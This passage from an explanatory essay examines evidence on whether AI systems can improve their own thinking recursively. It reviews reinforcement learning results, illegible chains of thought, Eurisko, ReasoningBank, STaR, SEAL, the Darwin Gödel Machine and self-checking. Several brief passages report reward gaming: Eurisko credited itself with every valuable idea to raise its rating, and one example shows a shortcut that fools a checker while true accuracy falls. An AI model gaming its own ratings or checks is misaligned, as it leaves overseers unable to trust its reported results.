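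A model seems to need some experience of combining steps, as well as knowledge of each step, before reinforcement learning can turn a sequence into a single method. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained two models that had seen rules for shortening strings equally often. The model that had seen fewer examples of the rules being applied several times in a row developed far fewer shortcuts.

Models that can look things up may gain more from training than models that only reason. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that, after three rounds of training, did better in two attempts than its starting model did in 16. That is a large improvement, but many base models in Yue and colleagues' tests needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with their trained versions, so 16 attempts are too few to rule out that training only made the agent use its existing abilities more reliably.

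### Why the results conflict

A fall in pass@k does not prove that a model has learned nothing new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain this with a calculation. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion. More practice on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can make the model favour a few approaches and stop using others, including some it would need for different problems.

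They saw this happen when they trained a model for mathematics with seven billion weights. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average accuracy on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

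Some of the problems may have changed category by luck, but another of their experiments is more convincing. They trained the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Ordinary training may therefore produce some new abilities that don't show up in the total score.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it raised pass@32 when it started from a model that had only learned to predict text, but it mostly sharpened a model that had already studied worked solutions to the same questions. This helps explain Yang's results, since those models had all learned to reason before the training Yang measured.

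A rise in pass@k does not prove that a model has found a new method, either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can solve more problems because training made a rare but valid strategy more common.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines new abilities more strictly, requiring a problem that the original model could not solve with any number of attempts. But *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model normally gives every possible text some chance of appearing. With unlimited attempts, even a very bad model would eventually write every proof. The paper therefore considers what a model can solve with a large but finite amount of computing. By this standard, a model trained with the paper's own method solved three competition problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained one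 did.

There is no sharp line between using old steps more reliably and finding a new solution. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would get all ten right once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will get all ten right about 35% of the time. Each step has only become more reliable, but for practical purposes the model can now solve a problem it couldn't before.

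Training could not start with that problem, because the model would almost never solve it and earn a reward. It could start with easier problems that use the same steps, or it could reward partial progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded partial progress towards a behaviour that the base model showed about 0.5% of the time. This raised the rate to nearly 50%, whereas rewarding only complete success failed to teach the behaviour. But training can reward partial progress only if someone can recognise a good step before seeing the final result.

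Ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to make existing reasoning more reliable, but it can also produce new methods by combining parts that a model already has. This matters because many human inventions are combinations of old ideas. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, which may be better at combining existing skills.

A foom would also require each new method to make the next one easier to find, and none of these experiments tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues' model, which found new shortcuts at an increasing rate until about round 10,000. The rate then fell, although the model kept finding some until the end. A language with only 20 letters may have run short of useful shortcuts, so we can't infer that the same would happen in mathematics or AI research.

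### Reasoning that people can't read

Some reasoning models write strange chains of thought, as we might expect if training sometimes produced a radically new way of thinking. In one experiment, 14 models, ten of them reasoning models, answered graduate-level science questions. All the reasoning models except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote passages that barely resembled human language, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. In one chain of thought about a chemical reaction, the name "Sibelius" appears in the middle of a sentence about where an atom went. DeepSeek-V3, from which R1 and R1-Zero were trained, almost never wrote like this, so reinforcement learning probably caused it.

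The researcher then tested whether the illegible text affected the model's answers. He cut off QwQ's chains of thought where they became illegible and made the model answer using only the legible part before that point. QwQ gave 36% more wrong answers. This suggests that the illegible text was useful, but the cut also removed all later reasoning, so some of the extra mistakes may have come from stopping early.

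Even if the illegible text was useful, it may not have been better than ordinary language. QwQ also answered every question 100 times, which allowed a comparison of more and less legible attempts at the same question. If the model had invented a more powerful way to reason, the illegible attempts should have been right more often. The average correlation between legibility and correctness was only 0.06, close to zero. The Claude models also performed very well with readable reasoning.

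A more ordinary explanation is that training rewards every word in a successful attempt, including words that contributed nothing. Some odd words might also help the model move on to its next idea without carrying any hidden meaning. However, DeepSeek found that rewarding a model for keeping to one language made it slightly worse at programming, though not at mathematics. That loss is small compared with the gain in readability, and it could arise simply because the model had an extra goal to satisfy.

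### Do reasoning models collapse on hard puzzles?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a widely discussed paper, seemed to show a limit to what reasoning models can do. It compared them with standard models on puzzles that the researchers could make larger by adding disks, checkers, blocks or river passengers. On small puzzles, the standard models did about as well or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The researchers interpreted this as a fundamental limit that longer reasoning only postponed.

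*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, disputed that interpretation. It argued that the test did not separate reasoning from typing, because some answers were too long for the models to write out. It also argued that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

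The disk puzzle, known as the Tower of Hanoi, illustrates the problem with counting moves. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767, but the same short rule solves both. A model that got 99.9% of its moves right would complete the ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time and the 15-disk puzzle practically never. Its accuracy on whole puzzles would collapse even though its understanding of the puzzle had not changed.

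The critics' explanation fits long puzzles well, and AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems far harder than any of these, so the collapse did not mark a general limit on reasoning. It did show that the models were weak at carrying out long procedures by hand. A model can often avoid this problem by writing a short program to list the moves. It can also check its work. If the model in the example caught and corrected nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would complete the ten-disk puzzle about 90% of the time instead of 36%, without having learned a better way to solve it.

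## What happens when a system's improved thinking is fed back into it?

The experiments on reasoning training show that a model can acquire new methods, but they don't show that acquiring one method makes the next easier to find. To test this directly, researchers would give the original and improved systems the same task of finding a further improvement, then compare how well they do. Few have done this, but many have fed a system's improvements back into it for several rounds, storing them in rules, notes, weights or code.

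### Eurisko's rules about rules

Douglas Lenat built Eurisko after an earlier program of his, AM (Automated Mathematician), failed. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It reached arithmetic and prime numbers, but after about 200 discoveries it began to define concepts like numbers that are both odd and even. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of AM's new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that rules written for sets were a poor guide to numbers, so he gave Eurisko the ability to study and change its own rules.

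At first this hardly worked. Each rule consisted mainly of two blocks of code, one for when to use the rule and one for what to do. Some ran to more than a page, and almost any change made the rule useless. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes gradually splitting the blocks into many small labelled parts, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Changes then began to produce useful rules. Eurisko also defined new kinds of parts itself, about one for every seven rules it found. But the biggest boost to its ability to improve its own rules came from a better notation, most of which a person supplied.

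Eurisko's best-known success was in the war game Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships. Lenat gave it 146 concepts from the game and a conventional starting fleet of about 20 large ships. Over some 10,000 simulated battles and 1,300 hours of computing, it designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. This fleet won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of Eurisko's best designs illegal or useless, but most of its general principles for the game still held. It used them to design a very different fleet and won again.

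Lenat played a large part in this. Every morning he went through the night's results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%, adding that neither could have won alone.

Eurisko sometimes learned how to make better rules. It once tried to generalise a successful rule by changing "and" to "or" in the conditions for using it. The new version seemed relevant far more often but never was, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One that survived was never to change "and" to "or" in a rule's conditions. In a simulation of evolving animals, Eurisko also found rules about which mutations go well together, such as thicker fur with a thicker layer of fat. The animals barely improved when mutations were random but improved quickly when these rules guided them. However,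 the rules about mutations didn't make it easier for Eurisko to find better rules.

Eurisko's results elsewhere were modest. In 500 hours on mathematics, it considered about 1,000 new concepts. About 200 were interesting, and 11 of those were valuable new rules, but it found no powerful rules specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought that great mathematicians might already have found everything within reach of such a simple search. Whenever Eurisko changed the code that controlled its own work, it introduced a bug. One of its first new rules earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable idea. Lenat had to put some of the code where Eurisko couldn't change it.

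Yudkowsky thought Eurisko stalled because it lacked insight, but Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, blamed the small amount of knowledge that AM and Eurisko started with. They compared the programs to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. People learn mostly by relating new things to what they already know, so a program that knows very little will learn slowly. Lenat spent the following years on Cyc, a huge hand-written collection of common knowledge. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) expected Cyc to be able to learn mostly on its own from about 1994, but this did not happen.

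Language models are a better test of this explanation than Cyc was, because they start with far more general knowledge than the million or so entries that Lenat and Feigenbaum thought would be enough. If a lack of knowledge was all that stopped Eurisko, loops built on language models should keep going. Someone could also test the explanations by running Eurisko again, and a run without Lenat's morning visits would be especially informative. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how the programs' files, long thought lost, turned up in a public archive from Stanford.

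### Longer thinking in one context

The shortest feedback loop occurs within a single session. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of longer thinking on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, then named some of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. Without writing out any reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even two numbers. R1, the reasoning model trained from it, could add about 200, and GPT-5 could add more than 1,000.

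As with the Tower of Hanoi, small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete without a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, the model has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps in a row. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

The researchers also found a feedback loop that makes performance worse. They named one word per turn and asked the model for a running total. Even the best model in their first tests, which had 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, though it never got the first turn wrong. The error rate rose as the task went on, so the failures were not just the result of a small, constant error rate adding up over many turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong.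 The more mistakes the context contained, the more likely the model was to make another. Much larger models had the same problem, even though they handled 100 turns almost perfectly when all the earlier answers were right.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every previous answer in the context was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to prioritize correct answers over continuing the text in the same style. But the software also removed their chains of thought from earlier turns, and in the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to those turns. Their old mistakes may have had little effect mainly because the models ignored them. A model that is improving its thinking can't ignore its earlier thoughts, because it has to build on them. The experiment also didn't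 test whether a reasoning model recovers from a mistake in the middle of a chain of thought.

Other ways of spending more effort on a single answer reach their limits fairly soon. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of 34 set-ups, including repeated revision, debates between models, and taking the most common of many answers. The best set-up beat an ordinary chain of thought by 7.1 percentage points but used about 20 times as much computation. Taking the most common answer stopped helping early. In another study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of change between successive versions fell by 55%, and the later versions were mostly rewordings. A single outside check in the third round was enough to restart progress.

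### Saved lessons

Notes can carry an improvement from one session to the next. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, tested this with agents (models that act through tools) on tasks such as finding information on a shopping site or managing a software project. The weights stayed fixed and the memory started empty. For each task in turn:

1. The system searched its memory for lessons from similar tasks and added them to the agent's instructions.
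2. The agent attempted the task.
3. A language model judged whether the attempt had succeeded, without seeing the right answer.
4. The model wrote down several short lessons. Successes supplied strategies and failures supplied mistakes to avoid.
5. The system added these lessons to the memory.

The researchers compared this with having no memory, saving full records of past attempts, and saving only the routines that had worked. They also tried a version that made five attempts at each task and drew lessons from comparing them. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed on WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents.

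| Model | No memory | Full records | Successful routines | Lessons | Lessons from five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 |

The content of a model's memory mattered more than having a memory at all. Saving full records added only about one or two points, and for Claude, saving successful routines was slightly worse than having no memory. Saving lessons added 4.6 to 8.3 points. This is good evidence for improvement by thinking, because the models produced the lessons through their own reasoning, and the lessons helped with later tasks.

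There is also some evidence of a loop. With the lessons, agents needed 9% to 16% fewer steps per task. Since the system finds new lessons by attempting tasks, each new batch took less work to collect, provided that later attempts taught as much as earlier ones. We can't tell whether they did, because the success rates are averages over all the tasks. Even if they did, all the lessons together shortened the search for new ones by about a tenth, while each method in the notation example shortened the search for the next one by a third.

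Ouyang and colleagues describe a "positive feedback loop" in which better lessons lead to more promising attempts, which then produce better lessons. Making five attempts at each task added another 2.4 to 3.0 points. But five attempts would provide more material for lessons even without any feedback, and the instructions for writing lessons never changed.

#### Notes that wear away

A model that keeps rewriting its notes can also lose what it has learned. Each rewrite drops a few details, and after many rewrites the most useful ones may be gone, a problem that *Agentic Context Engineering (2025)* calls "context collapse." Models also tend to write short summaries, which leave out specialist knowledge. The paper's method instead treats the notes as a playbook made up of separate entries. One step generates attempts, another reflects on them, and a third adds or edits individual entries without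 rewriting the rest. The method beat strong alternatives by 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

People designed that three-step procedure, and it stays the same however long the playbook becomes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution (2026)* lets the procedure itself improve. The system evolves skills for building a context, and an agent then uses those skills to learn from its attempts and write the context. This is much closer to a model finding better ways to find methods.

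But models are not reliably good at writing instructions for themselves. In this field, a skill is a document that tells an agent how to do a type of task, often with some code attached. Chen and colleagues report that on one test, skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models made no measurable difference. This seems to conflict with ReasoningBank. The difference may be that ReasoningBank's lessons came from attempts at closely related tasks, whereas a model writing a general guide has to anticipate what will go wrong. Several systems from 2026 try to close the gap by having the model revise its skills after seeing how well they work.

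Good notes can also hold a model back. In a study cited by Chen and colleagues, records of earlier failures helped agents progress faster on open-ended research tasks, but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying a new approach. Eurisko's rules may have had the same drawback, since a rule meant to remove bad ideas can also remove a good idea that is unfamiliar.

#### What very long contexts could add

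ReasoningBank shows the agent only a few lessons at a time, chosen because they resemble the current task. A context of a million tokens could hold about 5,000 lessons of 200 tokens each. A model could then keep the details that summaries lose, and use a lesson from an apparently unrelated task. It could also look across all its lessons at once to see which kinds had helped, which it would need to do to write better ones.

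A longer context doesn't guarantee any of this. The larger models in the running-total experiment handled a long history well when it was correct and badly when it was full of mistakes. Five thousand lessons written by a model that sometimes misjudges its own success would include many wrong ones. Very long contexts would therefore help most if the model, or something else, also removed bad notes, which ReasoningBank doesn't do.

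### Training on one's own reasoning

An improvement stored in the weights is available in every session and takes up no context. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) was an influential early example of this from 2022. A model wrote out its reasoning for a set of questions with known answers. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to right answers, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. With only a few worked examples to imitate, a model with six billion weights scored 37% on a test of common-sense questions. After training with STaR, it scored 72.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on the answers alone raised its score to 60%.

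Each round of STaR made the next one more productive, because a model that solves more questions has more good reasoning to learn from. But the number of questions was limited, and the model learned nothing from those it always got wrong. The researchers eased the second problem by telling the model the right answer and asking it to explain why it was right. They stopped when the scores levelled off. They also started every round from the original weights, to avoid fitting the model too closely to its own output, so only the collection of reasoning carried over.

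Continuing to train the same weights can make performance fall, not just level off. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which a model's programming scores rose over successive rounds of reinforcement learning, then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. A program checked the answers throughout, so bad marking did not cause the collapse, and two standard ways of limiting changes to the weights did not prevent it. Another group found that companies can repeatedly train a model and keep the behaviour it has learned without learning anything about how to run the next round, which the group called "scientific amnesia".

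#### A model that writes its own lessons

SEAL, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2025, trains a model to teach itself. Given a new passage or a few example puzzles, the model writes a "self-edit", which might restate the passage as a list of its implications or choose training settings. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model using the self-edit and tests the result. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of self-edit that led to good results.

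In most of the other experiments, the score measured how well a system did a task. SEAL's reward measures how much the model improved by following its own instructions, called self-edits, so a higher score means it has become better at this kind of self-improvement. In one experiment, a small model had to learn visual puzzles from a few examples. Before reinforcement learning, 20% of its self-edits led to a correct solution, and afterwards 72% did. Self-edits designed by people reached 100%, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right training.

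Another experiment tested whether a model could answer questions about a passage that was no longer in its context. When trained on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5% correctly. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, it answered 47.0% correctly when trained on its own notes, slightly more than when trained on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 (46.3%).

SEAL is probably the clearest case of a language model getting better at improving itself, but the skill is narrow. The model learned to write better study notes, but people designed the reinforcement learning that taught it to do so, and it didn't learn to improve that process. When the researchers applied self-edits for one passage after another, the model gradually forgot what it had learned from the earlier ones. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, is a serious obstacle to a loop in which each improvement builds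 on the last. The method also takes a lot of compute, because testing a self-edit means fine-tuning a model.

Some researchers try to combine notes and weights. Chen and colleagues describe systems that give a model a periodic "sleep" phase, in which it updates its weights with what it has learned from the context.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, improves by redesigning its scaffold, the code that lets a language model write software. The scaffold starts out simple, and the model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and has it propose a change to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks. Any version that still works can join the archive, even with a mediocre score, because a later change might improve it.

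After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The changes included better tools for editing files and a procedure for producing several solutions and choosing among them.

The researchers also came close to testing the loop directly. In one version of the experiment, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in programming could not help with later improvements. That version did significantly worse, which means the improved agents were better at improving agents, as recursion requires. It helps a great deal that the agent is tested on editing code and also improves itself by editing code. By contrast, someone who gets better at chess doesn't automatically get better at learning chess. The loop still depended on a fixed language model and on a way of choosing agents that people had designed.

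Newer systems are designed to have fewer of these fixed parts. Chen and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its tests as its agents improve, and Escher-Loop, in which agents that improve other agents also improve themselves.

They also describe a system that ran the whole later training of a model with 30 billion weights. It proposed changes to the data and the training procedure, launched the runs and selected what to keep, for four rounds over several weeks without human involvement. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, it detected that its internal test scores were reaching new highs while its results on the outside test stayed the same, and it began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a change. This improved how the system searched for improvements,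 and nobody had told it to do so. But it happened only once, and people had chosen the goal.

### How typical is this?

The table compares the systems that ran for several rounds or carried lessons from one task to another.

| System | What improved | What judged it | How long it ran | Where it stopped | Did it get better at improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Rules, concepts and notation | Simulations, its own ratings and Lenat | Some 10,000 battles in Traveller | Few powerful rules in well-studied fields | Somewhat, with Lenat's help |
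| ReasoningBank | Saved lessons | A language model | One pass through the tasks | 46% to 54% of tasks completed | Slightly: attempts took fewer steps |
| STaR | Weights | Known answers | Until scores levelled off | Questions it could not solve | Slightly: more reasoning to train on each round |
| SEAL | Weights, and skill at writing training data | Tests after each update | Two rounds in the experiment with passages | Later updates erased earlier ones | Yes, at writing training data |
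| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold code | Programming tests | 80 rounds | 50% on SWE-bench when the run ended | Yes, at editing agents |
| Autonomous training run | Data and training procedure | Internal and outside tests | Four rounds | Just below the best human entry | It corrected its search once |

The last column shows that several of these systems got slightly better at making improvements, which is more support for foom than a sceptic might expect. But each did so at one narrow part of the work, while people designed the rest, and none of the experiments showed gains that grew from round to round. The scores don't entirely rule out such growth, because any improvement will eventually look slower on a test with a maximum of 100%.

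These examples are, if anything, more ambitious than most. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers they surveyed studied what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard. Agents that rewrite themselves almost always change one carefully isolated component. The survey cites one group of researchers who object that people still write the procedure these systems use to improve themselves, when that procedure is the part that should be able to change. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) similarly lists training on a system's own output, self-made tasks and self-made rewards as working methods, but describes full recursive self-improvement as "currently theoretical".

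Lenat's explanation for the stall now looks incomplete. Language models have the broad knowledge that Eurisko lacked, and their self-improvement loops get further with less help, but their gains still level off. The obstacles are also more varied than his explanation suggests. STaR ran out of questions it could learn from, SEAL lost some of what it had learned earlier, and repeated rewriting removed detail from notes.

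Chen and colleagues suggest that mature self-improving systems may look more like a growing collection of tested procedures than an ever-rising intelligence, with the underlying model's basic ability growing much more slowly than the collection. Most of these results fit that description, though the Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial exception because some of its tools made it better at making tools. The survey is also least informative about the most important cases, because the companies with the strongest models and the most computing power publish only some of their work. If a self-improvement loop had kept going inside one of them, it might not appear in the literature.

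## Can thinking improve without checks from outside?

Most of the loops in these experiments relied on a check that the model did not control, such as an answer key, a set of programming tests or Lenat's own judgment. Byrnes's locked-up mathematicians have no such check, yet he is surely right that they would learn more mathematics. Language models already generate ideas easily, and a scaffold can save as many as needed. Whether a model could keep improving by thinking therefore depends mostly on how well it can pick out the good ideas.

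### Training a model on its own guesses

Suppose a model gives the right answer to the staircase puzzle, 89, in 30% of its attempts. If engineers collect a very large number of attempts, mistakes included, and fine-tune the model on all of them, its success rate will, on average, stay at 30%.

Let p be the probability that the model answers correctly. Training on a right answer raises log p, and training on a wrong one raises log(1 − p). The slope of log p is 1/p, so at p = 0.3 each right answer pushes p up with a strength of about 3.33. The slope of log(1 − p) is −1/(1 − p), so each wrong answer pushes p down with a strength of about 1.43. Each right answer has a stronger effect, but wrong answers are more common, so the average push is 0.3 × 3.33 − 0.7 × 1.43 = 0.

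The same thing happens with any number of possible texts. If p(x) is the probability of a text x, and ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the weights, the average push is:

Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σ p(x) · ∇p(x)/p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

The last steps work because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

Software often samples more narrowly than this, favouring whatever the model is already most likely to produce. Training on those samples makes the model more confident in its most common answer, which helps only if that answer is correct. Suppose the model answers 55 (the right answer for nine steps) in 45% of attempts, 89 (the correct answer here) in 30%, and 144 (the right answer for eleven steps) in 25%. The software squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, and engineers train the model on the result. After one round,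 the model answers 55 in 57% of attempts. After three rounds, it answers 55 in 95% of attempts and 89 in only 4%. If 89 had started out as the most common answer, the same procedure would have made the model almost always right.

### Adding a checker

Now suppose a checker looks at each attempt before training and accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 30 are right, and the checker accepts 27 of them. It also accepts 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so 27 of the 41 accepted answers, or 66%, are right. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, its accuracy rises from 30% to 66%.

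The odds that an answer is right start at 30 to 70, and the checker's acceptance multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often multiplies the odds by 1, so 30% stays 30% whether the judge is strict or lenient. A checker can help even if it can't solve the puzzle and makes many mistakes, as long as it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

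Repeating the process with the same checker multiplies the odds by 4.5 each time, which gives 90% after two rounds and 98% after three. This assumes that the checker's mistakes are random, so that every wrong answer has a 20% chance of getting through. But suppose that the 14 wrong answers it accepted all came from one plausible shortcut, which it always accepts, and that it rejects every other mistake. The first round goes as before. After that, the shortcut is the only mistake left, so the checker removes no wrong answers but still rejects 10% of right ones.

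| Rounds of training | Accuracy if the checker's mistakes are random | Accuracy if one mistake always passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 63% |
| 3 | 98% | 61% |
| 8 | Over 99% | 48% |

With the shortcut, the model's true accuracy falls after the first round, even as the checker accepts more of its attempts: 41% in the first round, 93% in the second and 95% in the eighth. Anyone who looked only at the checker's verdicts would think the training was going well. Saved notes can go wrong in the same way. If a judge always approves one bad piece of advice, the scaffold will keep loading it into new sessions, and later notes may build on it.

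### Can a model check its own work?

A model can sometimes check its own answers without help from a person or new data. Solving x² + 10x = 39 requires a method, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that x = 3 works. A model that guesses badly but multiplies well could improve its answers by substituting each guess into the equation, as long as it doesn't approve a guess just because it made it. Researchers call the advantage of checking over answering the generation-verification gap. Some tasks have hardly any gap. A long sum is about as hard to check as to do, and a model that has learned a wrong date will probably approve that date when checking.

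The early evidence was discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after revising it. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its revisions fix 30% of its wrong answers but spoil 10% of its right ones. It gains six right answers and loses eight, so its score falls to 78. A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil, so its revisions have to be more reliable to raise its score. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) took the opposite view, so the finding was disputed even for models of that period.

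*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap in accuracy between all of a model's answers and only those it rates highly. On school mathematics problems, when models from the Qwen-1.5 family gave a quick verdict on each answer, the relative gap was +7.5% for a model with 7 billion weights and −6.1% for one with 14 billion, which means that filtering made the larger model's answers less accurate. When the larger model wrote out its reasoning before judging, its gap rose to +1.8%. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, gained nothing from any method, but a model of the same size from the next generation usually gained a little. At that time, how well self-checking worked depended heavily on the model and on how researchers asked for the verdict.

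Reasoning models are much better at checking their own work, and ReasoningBank's agents improved with only a language model to judge their attempts. But R1-Zero learned to check itself because a program rewarded correct answers. A model trained this way can apply the habit to problems that no program can mark, so part of what looks like its own judgement comes from earlier outside checks. That judgement is still useful, just as a person who has had thousands of sums marked at school can do the next one without a teacher. It is unclear, though, how far it extends beyond the kinds of problem that the program marked.

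### Zenil's limit

Hector Zenil, who works on algorithmic information theory at King's College London, turned the problem with self-training into a general argument against an intelligence explosion. In January 2026 he argued that a model could not improve without limit by training on its own output, and that it would degenerate as the share of outside data in its training approached zero. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) revised the argument and dropped the second claim as too strong in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*.

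The revised argument begins with a model whose successor's only objective is to reproduce the model's output as accurately as possible. A perfect successor trained on unlimited samples would be identical to the original. But if each generation learns from only N samples of the last, the probability that two random answers differ falls by a fraction 1/N per generation, on average. With 100 samples each time, about 37% of the original variety is left after 100 generations, and eventually the model gives only one answer. This drift is random and doesn't favor the truth, so a model that started out right 30% of the time has a 30% chance of ending up always right and a 70% chance of ending up always wrong.

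Mixing in data from outside changes this, and a little may be enough. Suppose outside data make up half of the first round, a third of the second, a quarter of the third, and so on. Although the share shrinks towards zero, so does the model's error, with only a tenth of the original left after nine rounds. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, at least half of the error remains forever. In this simple model, the error shrinks towards zero if and only if the running total of the shares grows without limit. The calculation assumes that sampling noise is negligible.

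These results are correct, but they apply to a procedure that few serious attempts at self-improvement use. STaR and SEAL both select the outputs they train on, and this selection gives the successor a different objective. Zenil and colleagues accept this and rule out only improvement from copying alone. They point out that a chess program can learn almost entirely from games against itself because the rules determine who won, and that a theorem prover can learn from its own proofs because a checker rejects the invalid ones.

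Zenil and colleagues explain why a related objection is weaker than it seems: thinking cannot create information, so a model that only thinks must soon run out of things to learn. Suppose a coin is in one of eight closed boxes. The contents of the boxes already determine where the coin is, which takes three bits to state. Someone who has opened four of them has, on average, only two of those bits. Opening the rest adds nothing to what was in the boxes, but it tells that person where the coin is. Similarly, the axioms of arithmetic already imply every theorem that anyone will ever prove from them, but mathematicians still have many left to prove.

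Their subtitle says that the singularity is not near "without symbolic model synthesis", which they define as building and testing explicit things such as programs, equations and formal rules. They allow a neural network to count if it does this, so a model that writes a proof and runs it through a proof checker seems to qualify. They also describe the newest Claude and GPT models as no longer purely statistical. Their argument is therefore a good reason to expect little from a model that just rereads its own output, but only a weak reason to expect little from current systems.

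Their harder question is what happens when the judge has to improve too. The rules of chess never need to change, but an AI that improves across many fields will need better tests as it improves. In the table above, further training can't remove the shortcut until someone or something fixes the checker. If the model fixes the checker itself, it needs a way to check that the fix is an improvement, which raises the same problem again.

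### Byrnes's prediction

Byrnes expects language models to fail at this point. In a 2026 online discussion, another participant imagined a million copies of a future Claude model, each gathering a week of experience to train the next version. Byrnes thought it made little difference whether this experience trained a successor or the same model. He allowed that it might work a little for a model to think about what is true, write up its conclusions, and train only on the write-up. But some conclusions would be wrong, training would lock them in, and the model's confidence in them would lead to more mistakes. In the long run, he expected the model to become "dumber and dumber".

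This happens in the last column of the table, where accuracy jumps once and then declines. The example suggests that Byrnes's prediction is hard to test with short experiments, because the decline can start after a large, real gain. SEAL and the autonomous training run, for example, ran for only a few rounds. The decline also happens only if the model keeps approving a mistake that nothing else catches. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that agents that ran experiments and had people review their results would be in a different position from a model learning from unchecked text.

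Byrnes contrasts this with the history of mathematics, and discernment must explain much of the difference. But mathematicians could also check their work without outside help by looking for contradictions, and a model can do the same. A false result tends to contradict a true one sooner or later. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a formula holds for every number can find the mistake by trying a number for which it fails.

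He also has a broader doubt about language models. In early 2026, he said they struggle more the further a task is from anything in books, on the internet or in data that companies have commissioned. He compared them to chess programs, which keep getting better at chess without becoming good at everything else. If he is right, even a model with perfect checks would have too few good ideas to check.

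### The 2026 results in mathematics

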